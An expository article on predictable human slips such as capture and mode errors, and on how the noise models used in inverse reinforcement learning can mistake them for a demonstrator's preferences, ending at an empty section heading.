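# Capture errors and mode errors: predictable slips that noise models of demonstrators mistake for preferences

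## Slips, demonstrations and the noise models that interpret them

In the psychology of human error, a slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, although the intention was right. For example, someone might put the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup, or type a sentence into a program that is waiting for a command. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses a record of a person's actions to estimate what that person, called the demonstrator, wants. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions. The usual methods treat demonstrators' slips as random noise. But many slips recur in the same circumstances, and a recurring slip does not look random, so the system may mistake it for something the demonstrator wants.

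In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Donald Norman describes driving home from his university. The route to the fish shop is almost the same as the route home, and the two separate at one turning. If the errand is not active enough in his mind when he reaches the turning, he drives home without fish. Suppose the car logs its position, and a program has to learn from the log what he wants on a Friday evening. The log shows that the car passed the turning and went home. Perhaps he did not care enough about fish to make the detour. Perhaps he wanted fish but wrongly believed that the shop had closed. Or perhaps he wanted fish, knew that the shop was open, and missed the turning. The log would be the same in all three cases, but he can do without fish only in the first. How much weight the program should give that explanation depends on how often a driver who wants fish would miss the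 turning.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The driver who missed the turning made a slip. The one who thought the shop had closed did what he intended, but his plan rested on a false belief, so he made a mistake. An action that follows from a wrong plan or a wrong goal is also a mistake. Psychologists often treat lapses as a third category, failures of memory in which a person forgets an intention or skips a step. Norman counts lapses as slips, and gives the example of an informant who stood staring into the refrigerator with no idea why. Norman's own drive home is partly a lapse, since he forgets the errand just before he follows the familiar route out of habit.

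Norman worked from roughly 1,000 incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, and the rest came from official accident reports and earlier collections, including the psychologist James Reason's. Such records show what kinds of slips people make, but they can't be used to calculate how often an action goes wrong, because nobody counted the times the same action went right.

He sorted the incidents by their presumed source. In his theory, skilled actions are controlled by schemas, organised bodies of knowledge that can direct a sequence of movements. An intention activates a high-level schema, which activates others for the component parts of the action. Each of these triggers only when the situation matches its conditions closely enough. The process can fail when the person forms the intention, when the schemas become active, or when they trigger.

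| Source of the slip | What goes wrong | Kinds of slip | Incident in Norman's article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forming the intention | The person misreads the situation or specifies the action too loosely | Mode errors, description errors | A soiled shirt goes into the toilet instead of the laundry basket |
| Activating the action | An unwanted sequence becomes active, or the wanted one fades | Capture errors, actions that something in view sets off, forgotten intentions, skipped or repeated steps | Someone counting photocopies goes from ten to Jack, Queen, King |
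| Triggering the action | An active sequence starts at the wrong moment, or never | Spoonerisms, blends of two actions, premature actions | A runner who is counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

In a capture error, a more practised action sequence replaces a similar intended one, as on the drive home. In a mode error, the person does something that would be right if the device or situation were in a different state. The name comes from text editors with separate modes for text and commands, whose users kept typing text in command mode and commands in text mode. In a description error, the person applies the intended action to a similar but wrong object or control. The shirt thrown into the toilet instead of the laundry basket is an example, because the two containers have similar shapes, though in this incident they were in different rooms.

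Norman places mode and description errors under the forming of the intention, even though a slip by definition starts from a right intention. He still counts them as slips because the goal was right. The typist was right to want to insert a word, but misread the machine's state. Norman leaves errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, which are mistakes, outside the scheme. The border between slips and mistakes is not perfectly sharp, since a typist who misreads the mode does hold a false belief about the machine.

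The categories also overlap. One man had dictated into a hand-held microphone for an hour, left the room to ask a question, and came back and picked up the telephone handset instead. Norman classifies this as a mode error but thinks a description error is also involved. The categories classify slips by cause, but a system that learns from demonstrations observes only the movement, which often fits several causes.

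### From a record to a reward

Reward inference uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position on the road. An *action* is something the demonstrator can do there, such as turning off or driving on. A *demonstration* is a list of states with the action the demonstrator took in each. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* R assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the demonstrator is trying to make the total large.

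The immediate reward is a poor guide to what a sensible person will do, because turning off the main road is worth nothing in itself. What counts is the *action value* Q(s, a), the total reward that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Turning off has a high Q for a driver who values fish, because the shop lies at the end of the road.

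The learner knows the states and actions and has to infer the reward function R. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, gave some of the first algorithms for this problem and assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a useless one that gives zero everywhere and so makes every action optimal. Another problem is that real behaviour is not optimal. If the learner assumes a driver who never makes mistakes, one missed turning rules out every reward function under which turning off was the better action.

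Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dealt with both troubles by keeping a probability for every candidate reward function and updating it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the learner's belief in a reward function before it has any data, D is the demonstration, and P(D | R) is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have produced it. P(D) only makes the results add up to one. Slips enter the calculation only through P(D | R). To compute this term, the learner needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible reward function.

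### The Boltzmann-rational and epsilon-noise models

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit the choices approach optimality (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

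Under the epsilon-noise model, the demonstrator takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the best one. If there are n actions and only one is best, that action has probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others has probability ε/n. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) uses a slightly more general form, which assigns one probability to each optimal action in a state and a lower one to each of the others.

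The fish errand illustrates the formulas. Suppose the detour reduces reward by 1 unit. Under one candidate reward function, fish is worth 3 units, so turning off is better than driving on by 2. Under the other, fish is worth nothing, so driving on is better by 1. The learner starts by giving each function a probability of one half, then sees the car drive on.

| Demonstrator model | Chance of driving on if fish is worth 3 | Chance of driving on if fish is worth nothing | Resulting belief that fish is worth nothing |
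| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 12% | 73% | 86% |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 0.2% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 95% |

So β also sets how much the learner infers from each action. Its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Yet Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by a rule of thumb.

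### Where the models came from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with a probability proportional to some positive weight. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) cites that work as a source of Boltzmann rationality. Setting the weight to exp(βQ) gives the formula above, which has the same form as Ludwig Boltzmann's law in statistical physics for the probability of a state with a given energy.

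Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into Bayesian reward inference. They argued that a demonstrator who tries to maximise reward should be more likely to choose actions with higher Q, and that an exponential has this property and is "easy to reason with". *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* calls the exponential term an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of Ramachandran and Amir's approach, though its own experiments also use demonstrators who choose by an exponential rule.

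A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made a better argument in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starting from whole paths instead of single actions. They measured features of the demonstrated routes, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and looked for the probability distribution over routes that has the same averages but expresses no further preference. This is the maximum entropy distribution, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Routes with equal reward are then equally probable, which the action-level formula does not guarantee. If three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability at every fork, so it gives the separate route a half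 and each of the others a quarter.

Ziebart and colleagues tried both versions on trips from the position logs of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They discarded trips that were too short, too cyclic or too noisy, fitted the models to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action model and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. This is decent evidence that noise models predict drivers well, but much weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, since a model that had learned a habitual wrong turning as a preference would also score well.

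The models are also convenient to compute with. When each action has only one possible outcome, fitting the path model is a convex problem, so a learner that keeps improving its estimate cannot get stuck at a local best that falls short of the overall best. Imperfect data no longer break the method, because every action has some probability under every reward function. Chan and colleagues call the Boltzmann model the most popular model of random choice in reward inference, and it remains in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, builds on the maximum-entropy version.

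Economists who study risky choice know the epsilon-noise model as the constant-error or "tremble" model, in which people follow their preferences except when they slip, as if their hand trembled. Melo and Lopes chose their version because it was simple and made their proofs easier. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly ruled out a demonstrator who takes random actions to explore, since such a person is seeking information rather than reward. A slip can look just like exploration to an observer, even though the person who makes it isn't trying to learn anything.

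### What both models assume about errors

Both models, in their standard form, treat errors as independent of earlier errors once the state and the reward are fixed, so the probability of a demonstration is a product with one factor per action. Ramachandran and Amir derive this from the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time or with what happened before. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) directly assumes that the demonstrator's actions are independent given the Q values. Laidlaw and Dragan work with paths, but the same independence holds. They divide the probability of a path up to and including the latest action by the probability of the path just before that action, so the earlier factors cancel and the result depends only on the current state. Under either model,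 a driver who missed the turning last Friday is no more likely to miss it this Friday than a driver with the same wishes who did not, so each miss counts as new evidence about those wishes.

A stationary policy can include a habitual slip, such as a driver missing the fish-shop turning on three Fridays in ten, year after year. The problem arises when the learner computes that policy from Q and a single noise parameter, because then only the reward can explain why the driver errs more often at this turning than at others.

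Under the Boltzmann model, the error rate depends on how much value the error loses. The odds between two actions are exp(β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))), so small errors are common and serious ones rare. With β = 1 and two actions, the driver misses a turning 12 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 units more than the alternative, and less than 2 per cent of the time if it is worth 4 units more. Under epsilon noise with ε = 0.1, the driver misses either turning 5 per cent of the time, and the rate would be the same however much value was at stake. Neither formula includes practice, hurry or a recent change of mode. Adding the hour or the driver's tiredness to the description of the state does not help the Boltzmann model, because they could change the error rate only by changing Q.

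Zheng, Liu and Ni object to this uniformity in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014), noting that a single known coefficient implies the same reliability for every demonstrated action. Economists have evidence that error rates change even in simple laboratory choices. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden fitted several models to two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of options. The best-fitting model included a tremble, and trembles became rarer as people gained experience.

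The last assumption concerns which wrong action occurs. Under epsilon noise, all wrong actions are equally likely. Under the Boltzmann model, a less bad action is more likely than a worse one, but two equally bad actions have equal probability, however much one of them resembles the right action or however often the demonstrator has performed it. Norman's incidents don't seem to fit either model. One person meant to pour orange juice into a glass but poured it into the coffee cup beside it. If the table holds a glass, a coffee cup and three other containers, including a sugar bowl, and pouring into any of the wrong ones is equally bad, then epsilon noise with ε = 0.1 gives the cup and the sugar bowl the same probability, 2 per cent.

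## Capture errors: when a strong habit takes over

The drive home without fish is a capture error, in which a practised sequence of actions replaces the similar one the person intended. Norman takes his classic example from William James, who wrote in 1890 about very absent-minded people going to their bedrooms to dress for dinner. They take off one garment after another, as they do every night, and end up in bed. In an example from Reason's collection, someone crossing the back porch to get the car out of the garage stopped to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket.

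### The conditions for capture

The two sequences have to overlap. James's diners undress in the same way whether they are about to change or to sleep. The overlap can also be just a place or a signal, which psychologists call a cue. In an experiment described in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021), people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a darkened meeting room, they ate more fresh popcorn than stale, like everyone else. The habit clearly depended on the surroundings, but eating the stale popcorn may not have been a slip, because nobody recorded what the cinema-goers meant to do.

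The rival sequence also has to be the stronger one. Norman writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." Practice is the main source of that strength, but Reason thought recent use matters too, and one of Norman's examples suggests he was right. The person who counted photocopies up to ten and went on to "Jack, Queen, King" had recently been playing cards. Almost everyone has counted past ten far more often than they have recited card ranks, so practice alone would have favoured eleven. A program that measured habit strength by counting lifetime repetitions would get this case wrong.

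Finally, the person's attention is usually elsewhere when the two sequences diverge. Habits make this more likely because they need little attention. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, had people report every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. People were often thinking about something unrelated when they did things they did almost daily in a stable setting, but their thoughts tended to match what they were doing when the behaviour was less habitual. The research did not count errors, so it is evidence about the opportunity for capture errors, not how often they occur.

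### The drive home, step by step

Norman calls his account an activation-trigger-schema system. The intention to drive home activates schemas for avoiding obstacles, keeping to a speed, braking and following the route. These schemas then trigger at the right moments, for example at a red light or a familiar junction. The driver needs to pay conscious attention only at critical choice points, and can otherwise talk to a passenger or listen to the radio.

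The trip to the fish shop uses nearly all the same schemas as the drive home. Norman supposes that memory stores the new route as a deviation from the familiar one, so the driver has to set up one extra schema, which should trigger at the turn. Until he gets there, the schemas for the drive home keep him on the right route.

What happens at the turning depends on how active each schema is and how well the situation matches its trigger conditions. Norman assumes the two trade off, so a very active schema can trigger on a partial match, while a weakly active one may not trigger even on a perfect match. The turning perfectly matches the fish schema, but if the driver has been thinking about something else, that schema may no longer be active enough to trigger, and the driver stays on the familiar route.

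The driver may not notice his error for some time. Norman argues that people monitor their actions at several levels, and that a check can find an error only if it compares an action with an intention at the same level of detail. The driver steers well, brakes in time and takes each bend on the way home correctly, so the low-level checks find nothing wrong. Only comparing his route with the errand would reveal the error, and he has lost track of the errand.

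This account is plausible, but it is mostly a way of interpreting incidents after they have happened. Norman gave no activation levels and no probability of missing the turning. He kept the model general because he thought the data did not justify more detail. He suggested that the trade-off between activation and match was an obvious place to start experiments, and he expected that researchers could reproduce capture errors in the laboratory.

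### Slips that look like capture

Something in view can trigger the wrong action even when no stronger habit favours it. Norman calls these slips data-driven. One of his informants, standing in front of a room he was assigning to a visitor, decided to phone the department secretary to tell her the room number. He dialled the room number instead of hers. He knew her number well because it had been his own for four years. Practice therefore favoured the correct action, and a learner that modelled only habit strength would have predicted no slip.

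The border is not always this clear. In the Stroop task, people see the word "blue" printed in red ink and have to name the ink colour. The printed word interferes with their answer, and Norman uses this as his main example of a data-driven error. But reading is also one of the most practised things an adult does, so habit probably contributes too.

A change of mind is different, because the intention itself changes. A driver who remembers the fish at the turning, decides that he is too tired and drives on makes no slip. The driver who slipped would have turned off if a passenger had reminded him. (Whether the habit of driving straight home also expresses something he wants is a separate question.)

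### How often people slip

Diaries give a rough idea of how often people make slips. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, which replicated earlier research by Reason, 189 volunteers wrote down their slips for a week. They recorded 6.4 on average, nearly one a day, with a standard deviation of 4.9. This is probably an undercount, since people can't record slips they fail to notice, and it includes every kind of slip, not just capture errors.

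Some field research comes closer to measuring capture errors. Wood et al. cite a survey in which 25 per cent of consumers had meant to use a newly bought product but fell back on their old habits. Smokers in British pubs also reported starting to light up after the law had banned smoking there. In both cases, people knew what they had intended to do, but an old habit replaced it. The 25 per cent is a share of people, so it doesn't give the chance of a slip on any one occasion.

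Estimating that chance also requires counting the successes. In one laboratory experiment, 22 students made 50 cups of instant coffee per session, adding cream and sugar in an order that they varied from cup to cup. On most trials the experimenter called "Freeze!" and made them solve a subtraction problem before they went on. The interruption sometimes came just after they had poured in an ingredient, and sometimes just after they had stirred it in, when they were about to choose the next step. The researchers looked for wrong choices at that next step, such as adding sugar twice or leaving it out.

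| Interruption | Trials | Wrong next steps | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 270 | 0 | 0% |
| After stirring, just before the choice | 471 | 4 | 0.8% |
| After pouring, midway through a step | 492 | 19 | 3.9% |

Five of these 23 errors were reaches that the student corrected partway. Undisturbed people may still slip occasionally, despite the zero in the first row, since a true error rate of about 1 per cent could have produced no errors in 270 trials.

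These slips bear on why people go wrong at choice points, though they were not strictly captures. The order varied, so neither continuation was much more practised than the other. The earlier interruption caused more slips than the one just before the choice. Norman and Reason both thought that people slip at choice points because they fail to make a special check, which would make the later interruption more harmful. The result better fits a rival theory, in which a person's memory of what they have already done is weakest in the middle of a step, when they don't need it, so a distraction then is more likely to erase it. Someone trying to predict slips from a record may therefore find the relevant event several actions before the error.

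Memory Key's *Even tiny interruptions can double or treble work errors* (2013) describes an experiment in which 300 people performed a fixed series of steps on a computer. A three-second interruption doubled the rate of errors in the sequence, and a four-second interruption tripled it.

Other researchers have produced slips by changing a routine after people have learned it. In *Inducing Slips of Action*, people made the most slips when the change affected the goal of a movement. Those who slipped more often in the laboratory also reported more failures of attention in daily life, so the task seems to measure a tendency that exists outside the laboratory. An analysis of response times before and after the errors suggested that people were not simply trading accuracy for speed. Pace may still play a part, since Clark (2010) found in *‘Oops! I can’t believe I did that!!’* that older adults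 avoided more of these slips than younger ones, apparently by working more slowly.

People also differ widely in how often they slip. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, trained 23 people to press a left or right key for each of six pictures of fruit, which earned them another fruit and some points. Before each block of trials in a later test, they announced that two of the fruits people could win would now lose them points. People had 1.5 seconds to press the key or hold back. The median participant pressed for a fruit that now lost them points on 5 of 72 occasions (7 per cent), but the range was 1 to 47. Watson and colleagues left the two people with 40 and 47 slips out of some of their brain-imaging analyses as potential outliers. A learner with only one demonstrator can't exclude outliers this way, and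 its demonstrator might slip as often as those two people did.

The same person's rate of slips probably varies with circumstances too. Wood et al. describe research in which people tired themselves by using their non-dominant hand for everyday activities. On those days they acted on their habits, good and bad, more often than usual, but did not keep up actions they performed only occasionally. The review also cites laboratory experiments in which stress made people rely more on habit. In the diary research, however, people who felt more stressed did not record more slips. The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments imposed stress at a particular moment, while the diary research compared people's general stress levels.

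### The remapping experiment

The clearest measurements of capture come from an experiment on time pressure. Psychologists had found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in people in the laboratory, even with long training. In *To break a habit, timing's everything*, Courter and Ahmed explain the idea that got around this problem, which is that people may prepare a habitual response quickly and then replace it with the right one before they act. The habit would then stay hidden unless something forced them to act early.

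The experiment had 22 participants. Each rested four fingers on four keys and learned which key to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols from the Phoenician alphabet. In one condition, they practised for four days and completed 4,000 trials. In the other, with a different set of symbols, they practised only until they knew the right keys. Everyone did both conditions, and the order varied between participants.

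The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the four symbols. Participants learned the new rule without time pressure, until they had answered each symbol correctly five times in a row. This took 44 trials on average after four days of practice and 40 after minimal practice. The difference was well within chance, so this test detected no habit after four days of practice.

The next test controlled how long people had to prepare. They heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment, up to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people could only guess, and were right about a quarter of the time. With more time, they became accurate on the two symbols whose keys had stayed the same. On the swapped symbols, people who had practised for four days often pressed the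 old key when they had between about 300 and 600 milliseconds, and increasingly pressed the new one when they had longer.

The researchers estimated the shortest preparation time at which people could begin to respond accurately. In the 300 milliseconds after that point, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice (95% confidence interval 20 to 30 points). In the next 300 milliseconds, the gap was 7 points. There was no reliable gap before people could respond accurately.

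This is strong evidence of capture, because the experiment rules out most other explanations. Participants had just shown that they knew the new rule, and their task was the same on every trial. General familiarity with the experiment does not explain the result either, because half of the participants completed the minimal-practice condition after four days of practice with other symbols and showed no sign of habit on the new symbols.

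Even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare, people made slightly more habitual errors after four days of practice than after minimal practice. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* nevertheless summarises the experiment as finding no difference beyond 600 milliseconds, and *The evaluation of devaluation* says that the effect of training disappeared at longer preparation times. The small remaining effect matters for demonstrations in which nobody is hurrying.

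In a second experiment, fourteen new participants practiced for longer, completing 20,000 trials over four weeks. This time the habit was visible even without time pressure. Participants needed 76 trials on average to learn the new rule, mostly because they kept pressing the old keys. They made these errors quickly. Under time pressure, they gave the old response 10 percentage points more often than the four-day group in the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible. In the next 300 milliseconds, the two groups hardly differed.

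The researchers suggest that practice had made people faster at preparing the old response, which left a longer period in which it was ready and the new one was not. People had also got used to responding quickly, so they were more likely to act within that period. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the habit had become stronger.

### Deriving the slip rate

The researchers turned this explanation into a model that gives the probability of a slip at each preparation time. Suppose a symbol appears at time zero. The habitual response becomes ready at time TA and the intended response at time TB, which is usually later. Both times vary independently from trial to trial, each following a normal distribution. The person has to act at time t and does whatever is ready at that moment.

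There are three possibilities. If neither response is ready, the person guesses. If the intended response is ready, the person gives it, because it replaces the habitual one. The person therefore gives the old response out of habit only when TA has passed and TB has not:

P(habit at t) = P(TA < t) × P(TB > t)

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the times are independent. For normal distributions with means μA and μB and standard deviations σA and σB, this becomes

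P(habit at t) = Φ((t − μA)/σA) × [1 − Φ((t − μB)/σB)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In an invented example, the habitual response is ready after 350 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the intended response after 550, with a standard deviation of 100. 450 milliseconds is two standard deviations above the habitual response's mean, so that response has a 0.98 probability of being ready by then. It is one standard deviation below the intended response's mean, so the intended response has a 0.84 probability of not being ready. The product, 0.82, is the probability that only the habitual response is ready.

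| Preparation time | Habitual response ready | Intended response not ready | Old response from habit | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 ms | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 450 ms | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 600 ms | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 750 ms | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 900 ms | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

In the remaining cases, which make up most of those at 300 milliseconds, the person guesses. These numbers exaggerate the effect the experiment found, but the pattern is the same. Someone who slips four times out of five at 450 milliseconds almost never slips at 900. What the person wants and the values of the two actions are the same at both times, so neither the Boltzmann-rational model nor the epsilon-noise model can produce both slip rates with a single setting of its noise parameter.

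In the model, practice can also raise the slip rate just by speeding up the habitual response. If more practice lowers that response's average time from 350 to 300 milliseconds, the peak slip rate rises from about 0.84 to about 0.91 and comes earlier. When the researchers made this kind of adjustment to the model they had fitted to the four-day group, it closely predicted the results after 20 days.

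Under the formula as it stands, a person with enough time never slips, yet Norman's driver slipped after having the whole journey to prepare for the turning. The version that the researchers fitted to their data adds a parameter, ρ, the probability that the intended response, once ready, replaces the habitual one. If ρ is slightly below 1, the slip rate levels off at 1 − ρ as preparation time grows, instead of falling to zero. With ρ at 0.97, the rate at 900 milliseconds is 3 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent.

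In the model, people make capture errors either because they are hurried or because they fail to override the habit despite having enough time. The experiment measured the effect of hurry well but provides much less evidence about the second cause, which probably accounts for most slips like the missed turning. The model treats ρ as a constant, whereas the coffee experiment suggests that failures to override a habit depend on recent distractions. Courter and Ahmed also caution that a simple pairing of symbols with keys may not explain how people prepare more complex movements. The shape of the curve is therefore more likely to apply to other tasks than the number of milliseconds.

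Habits might also vary in strength, so that a person prepares the habitual response on only some trials. The researchers considered this possibility, but their method could hardly distinguish it from the possibility that a habit is either present or absent. People slip more after more practice, but the data don't show whether this is because the habit is stronger or just faster.

### Replications and disputes

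Several groups have replicated the main result. In the most recent replication, *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 28 people online for six days, with 1,440 trials each, and then reversed the correct responses for two of four pictures. With 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare, people were right 89 per cent of the time on the unchanged pictures and 64 per cent on the reversed ones. Old responses were 19 percentage points less common when people had 500 to 800 milliseconds to prepare, and 28 points less common with the longest preparation times.

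This replication is weaker than the original because it had no group with minimal practice. Some of the errors on reversed pictures may have occurred because people had not learned the new rule well enough to apply it quickly. The replication also allowed only two responses, so every wrong answer on a reversed picture was the old response, whether it came from habit or a guess. The low error rate on the unchanged pictures suggests that guessing was not the main cause.

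Rafei and colleagues gave another 29 people the same training, but tested them by announcing that one of the two rewards had lost its value rather than by changing the correct response. People were supposed to stop responding to the pictures that led to the devalued reward. This method, called outcome devaluation, is the standard test of habit in animals. Time pressure made much less difference in this test. Unwanted responses even increased slightly when people had more time, although much of the increase came from two participants who did the opposite of what they were told. When the researchers adjusted for how readily people responded at all, habitual responding did decline with more time, but far less than in the remapping group.

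One possible reason is that people who are unsure can choose to do nothing. Even with the least time to prepare, participants held back on about 83 per cent of the trials where they should have, which may have hidden a habit. So a task that requires people to act may produce far more capture errors than one that lets them wait, even if the habit is equally strong in both.

Another reason is that some of the unwanted responses may not have been slips. Participants' accuracy about which picture led to which reward had fallen from 93 per cent at the start to 79 per cent just before the test. The experimenters corrected the errors, but people who had known less still tended to show more apparently habitual behaviour. Someone who responds because they think a picture still leads to a valuable reward is making a mistake, not a slip. *The evaluation of devaluation* states in its subtitle that poor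 devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

This objection has less force against the remapping experiments. A person who believed in the old rule would press the old key however much time they had, but participants mostly pressed the new one when they had more time to prepare. A critic could still reply that people under pressure fall back on an outdated belief because it comes to mind faster. That would change the psychological explanation, but the person would still have wanted to press the correct key.

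Some psychologists go further and hold that all behaviour, including habit, serves a goal. Wood et al. discuss a professor who heads for his usual entrance although he knows it is closed for renovation. On the goal-based view, he still has some goal of using that door. Wood et al. object that nobody could refute this view, because after ruling out one goal, a researcher can always propose another. They also reanalysed three experiments by a critic of the habit account, in which people had switched to new responses when the old ones stopped earning points. People responded more slowly on the items designed to encourage a habit, and the delay shrank as they practised the new responses. This fits the idea that they had to suppress the old response before giving the new one.

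## Mode errors and description errors: the wrong state or the wrong object

A mode error requires only a wrong belief about the state of the device, not the stronger habit behind a capture error, so a person can make one while acting slowly and with full attention. Norman's informants typed the symbol that ends a text into programs that did not use it. One tried to push the carriage back by hand on a typewriter that had no movable carriage.

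### Typing "edit" in the wrong mode

In Norman's most destructive example, someone using an experimental text editor wants to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript. The editor is in command mode, so it treats each letter as a command. These commands delete the manuscript and make the deletion impossible to undo. Norman does not name the editor or list the steps, but his description matches Bravo, which Xerox researchers developed in the 1970s.

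| Key | Effect in text mode | Effect in command mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e | Inserts "e" | Selects everything in the document |
| d | Inserts "d" | Deletes the selection |
| i | Inserts "i" | Starts inserting text |
| t | Inserts "t" | Inserts "t", which becomes the only change that "undo" can reverse |

All four keystrokes were right for the task as the typist understood it. They would have been harmless in text mode, so the typist had no reason to hesitate. The Boltzmann-rational model has trouble explaining this error because it assumes that people rarely make mistakes that lead to very large losses. A large loss can deter people only if they foresee it, which they can't do when they are wrong about the mode.

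A learner's interpretation would depend heavily on what its log contained. A log of document changes would show someone selecting everything, deleting it and typing a "t", which looks like a deliberate fresh start. With a log of keystrokes and modes, the learner could see that the four keys spelled a word that belonged in the sentence.

### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountain about 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) contains the leading explanations, one of which is a mode error.

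The pilots set the descent by dialling a number on a panel, and the number's meaning depended on the autopilot's mode. In flight-path-angle mode, the digits 33 meant the planned descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have taken the aircraft down at about 800 feet per minute. In vertical-speed mode, the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, which is how fast the aircraft descended. A single button changed the vertical and lateral modes together, so steering by heading, as this crew did in the last turn, meant the autopilot was also in vertical-speed mode.

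Neither flight data recorder stored the mode, so the investigators simulated the last turn and the start of the descent in both modes. In angle mode, even the steepest angle the pilots could have dialled, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot also eases off as it nears its target. It would have done so at about 1,965 feet per minute in angle mode and 2,250 in vertical-speed mode, and the recorded data showed it easing off at about 2,250. A change of mode partway through would have jolted the controls, but the recording showed no jolt. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode throughout.

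The Commission was much less sure what the crew believed. It dismissed a deliberate steep descent as highly improbable, partly because the pilots knew about the high ground below and said nothing about a change of plan. It called two other explanations "quite probable". In the first, the crew thought the autopilot was in angle mode because they had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button, one that changed the altitude display between metres and feet. In the second, the captain knew the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode but dialled the number from the briefing without thinking about its unit. The Commission considered a fault in the panel much less likely, though it could not rule one out.

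The machine's mode is nearly certain, but the mode error is just one of two leading explanations, and the Commission did not rank it above the other. *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, also presents the mode error as a possibility that has not been conclusively established. The second explanation is also a slip, but it doesn't involve a false belief about the mode.

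The Commission's chapter on *Direct Causes of the Accident* describes conditions in which either slip would be easy to make and hard to notice. A late change of approach suddenly gave the crew a heavy workload. Both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway and left the descent to the autopilot. The display suited normal flight but did not give enough warning of a wrong setting. *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* reports that within a month the French authorities had warned airlines that pilots might confuse the two modes.

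The investigation also found that pilots in training had confused the modes fairly often, but that crews generally noticed and corrected these errors quickly. Reported incidents suggested that errors went unnoticed for some time roughly once in 100,000 flying hours. This figure depends on what crews chose to report, and it excludes errors that pilots caught quickly.

Certification tests had given no warning. Observers counted 81 crew errors on 50 test flights and 16 more in 20 simulator sessions, but found no misuse of the flight modes that they could blame on the cockpit's design. This is weak evidence of safety, because if an unnoticed mode error happens once in 100,000 hours, 50 flights will almost certainly not include one. The surviving documents also leave some doubt about which modes the test crews used.

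### What changes the rate of mode errors

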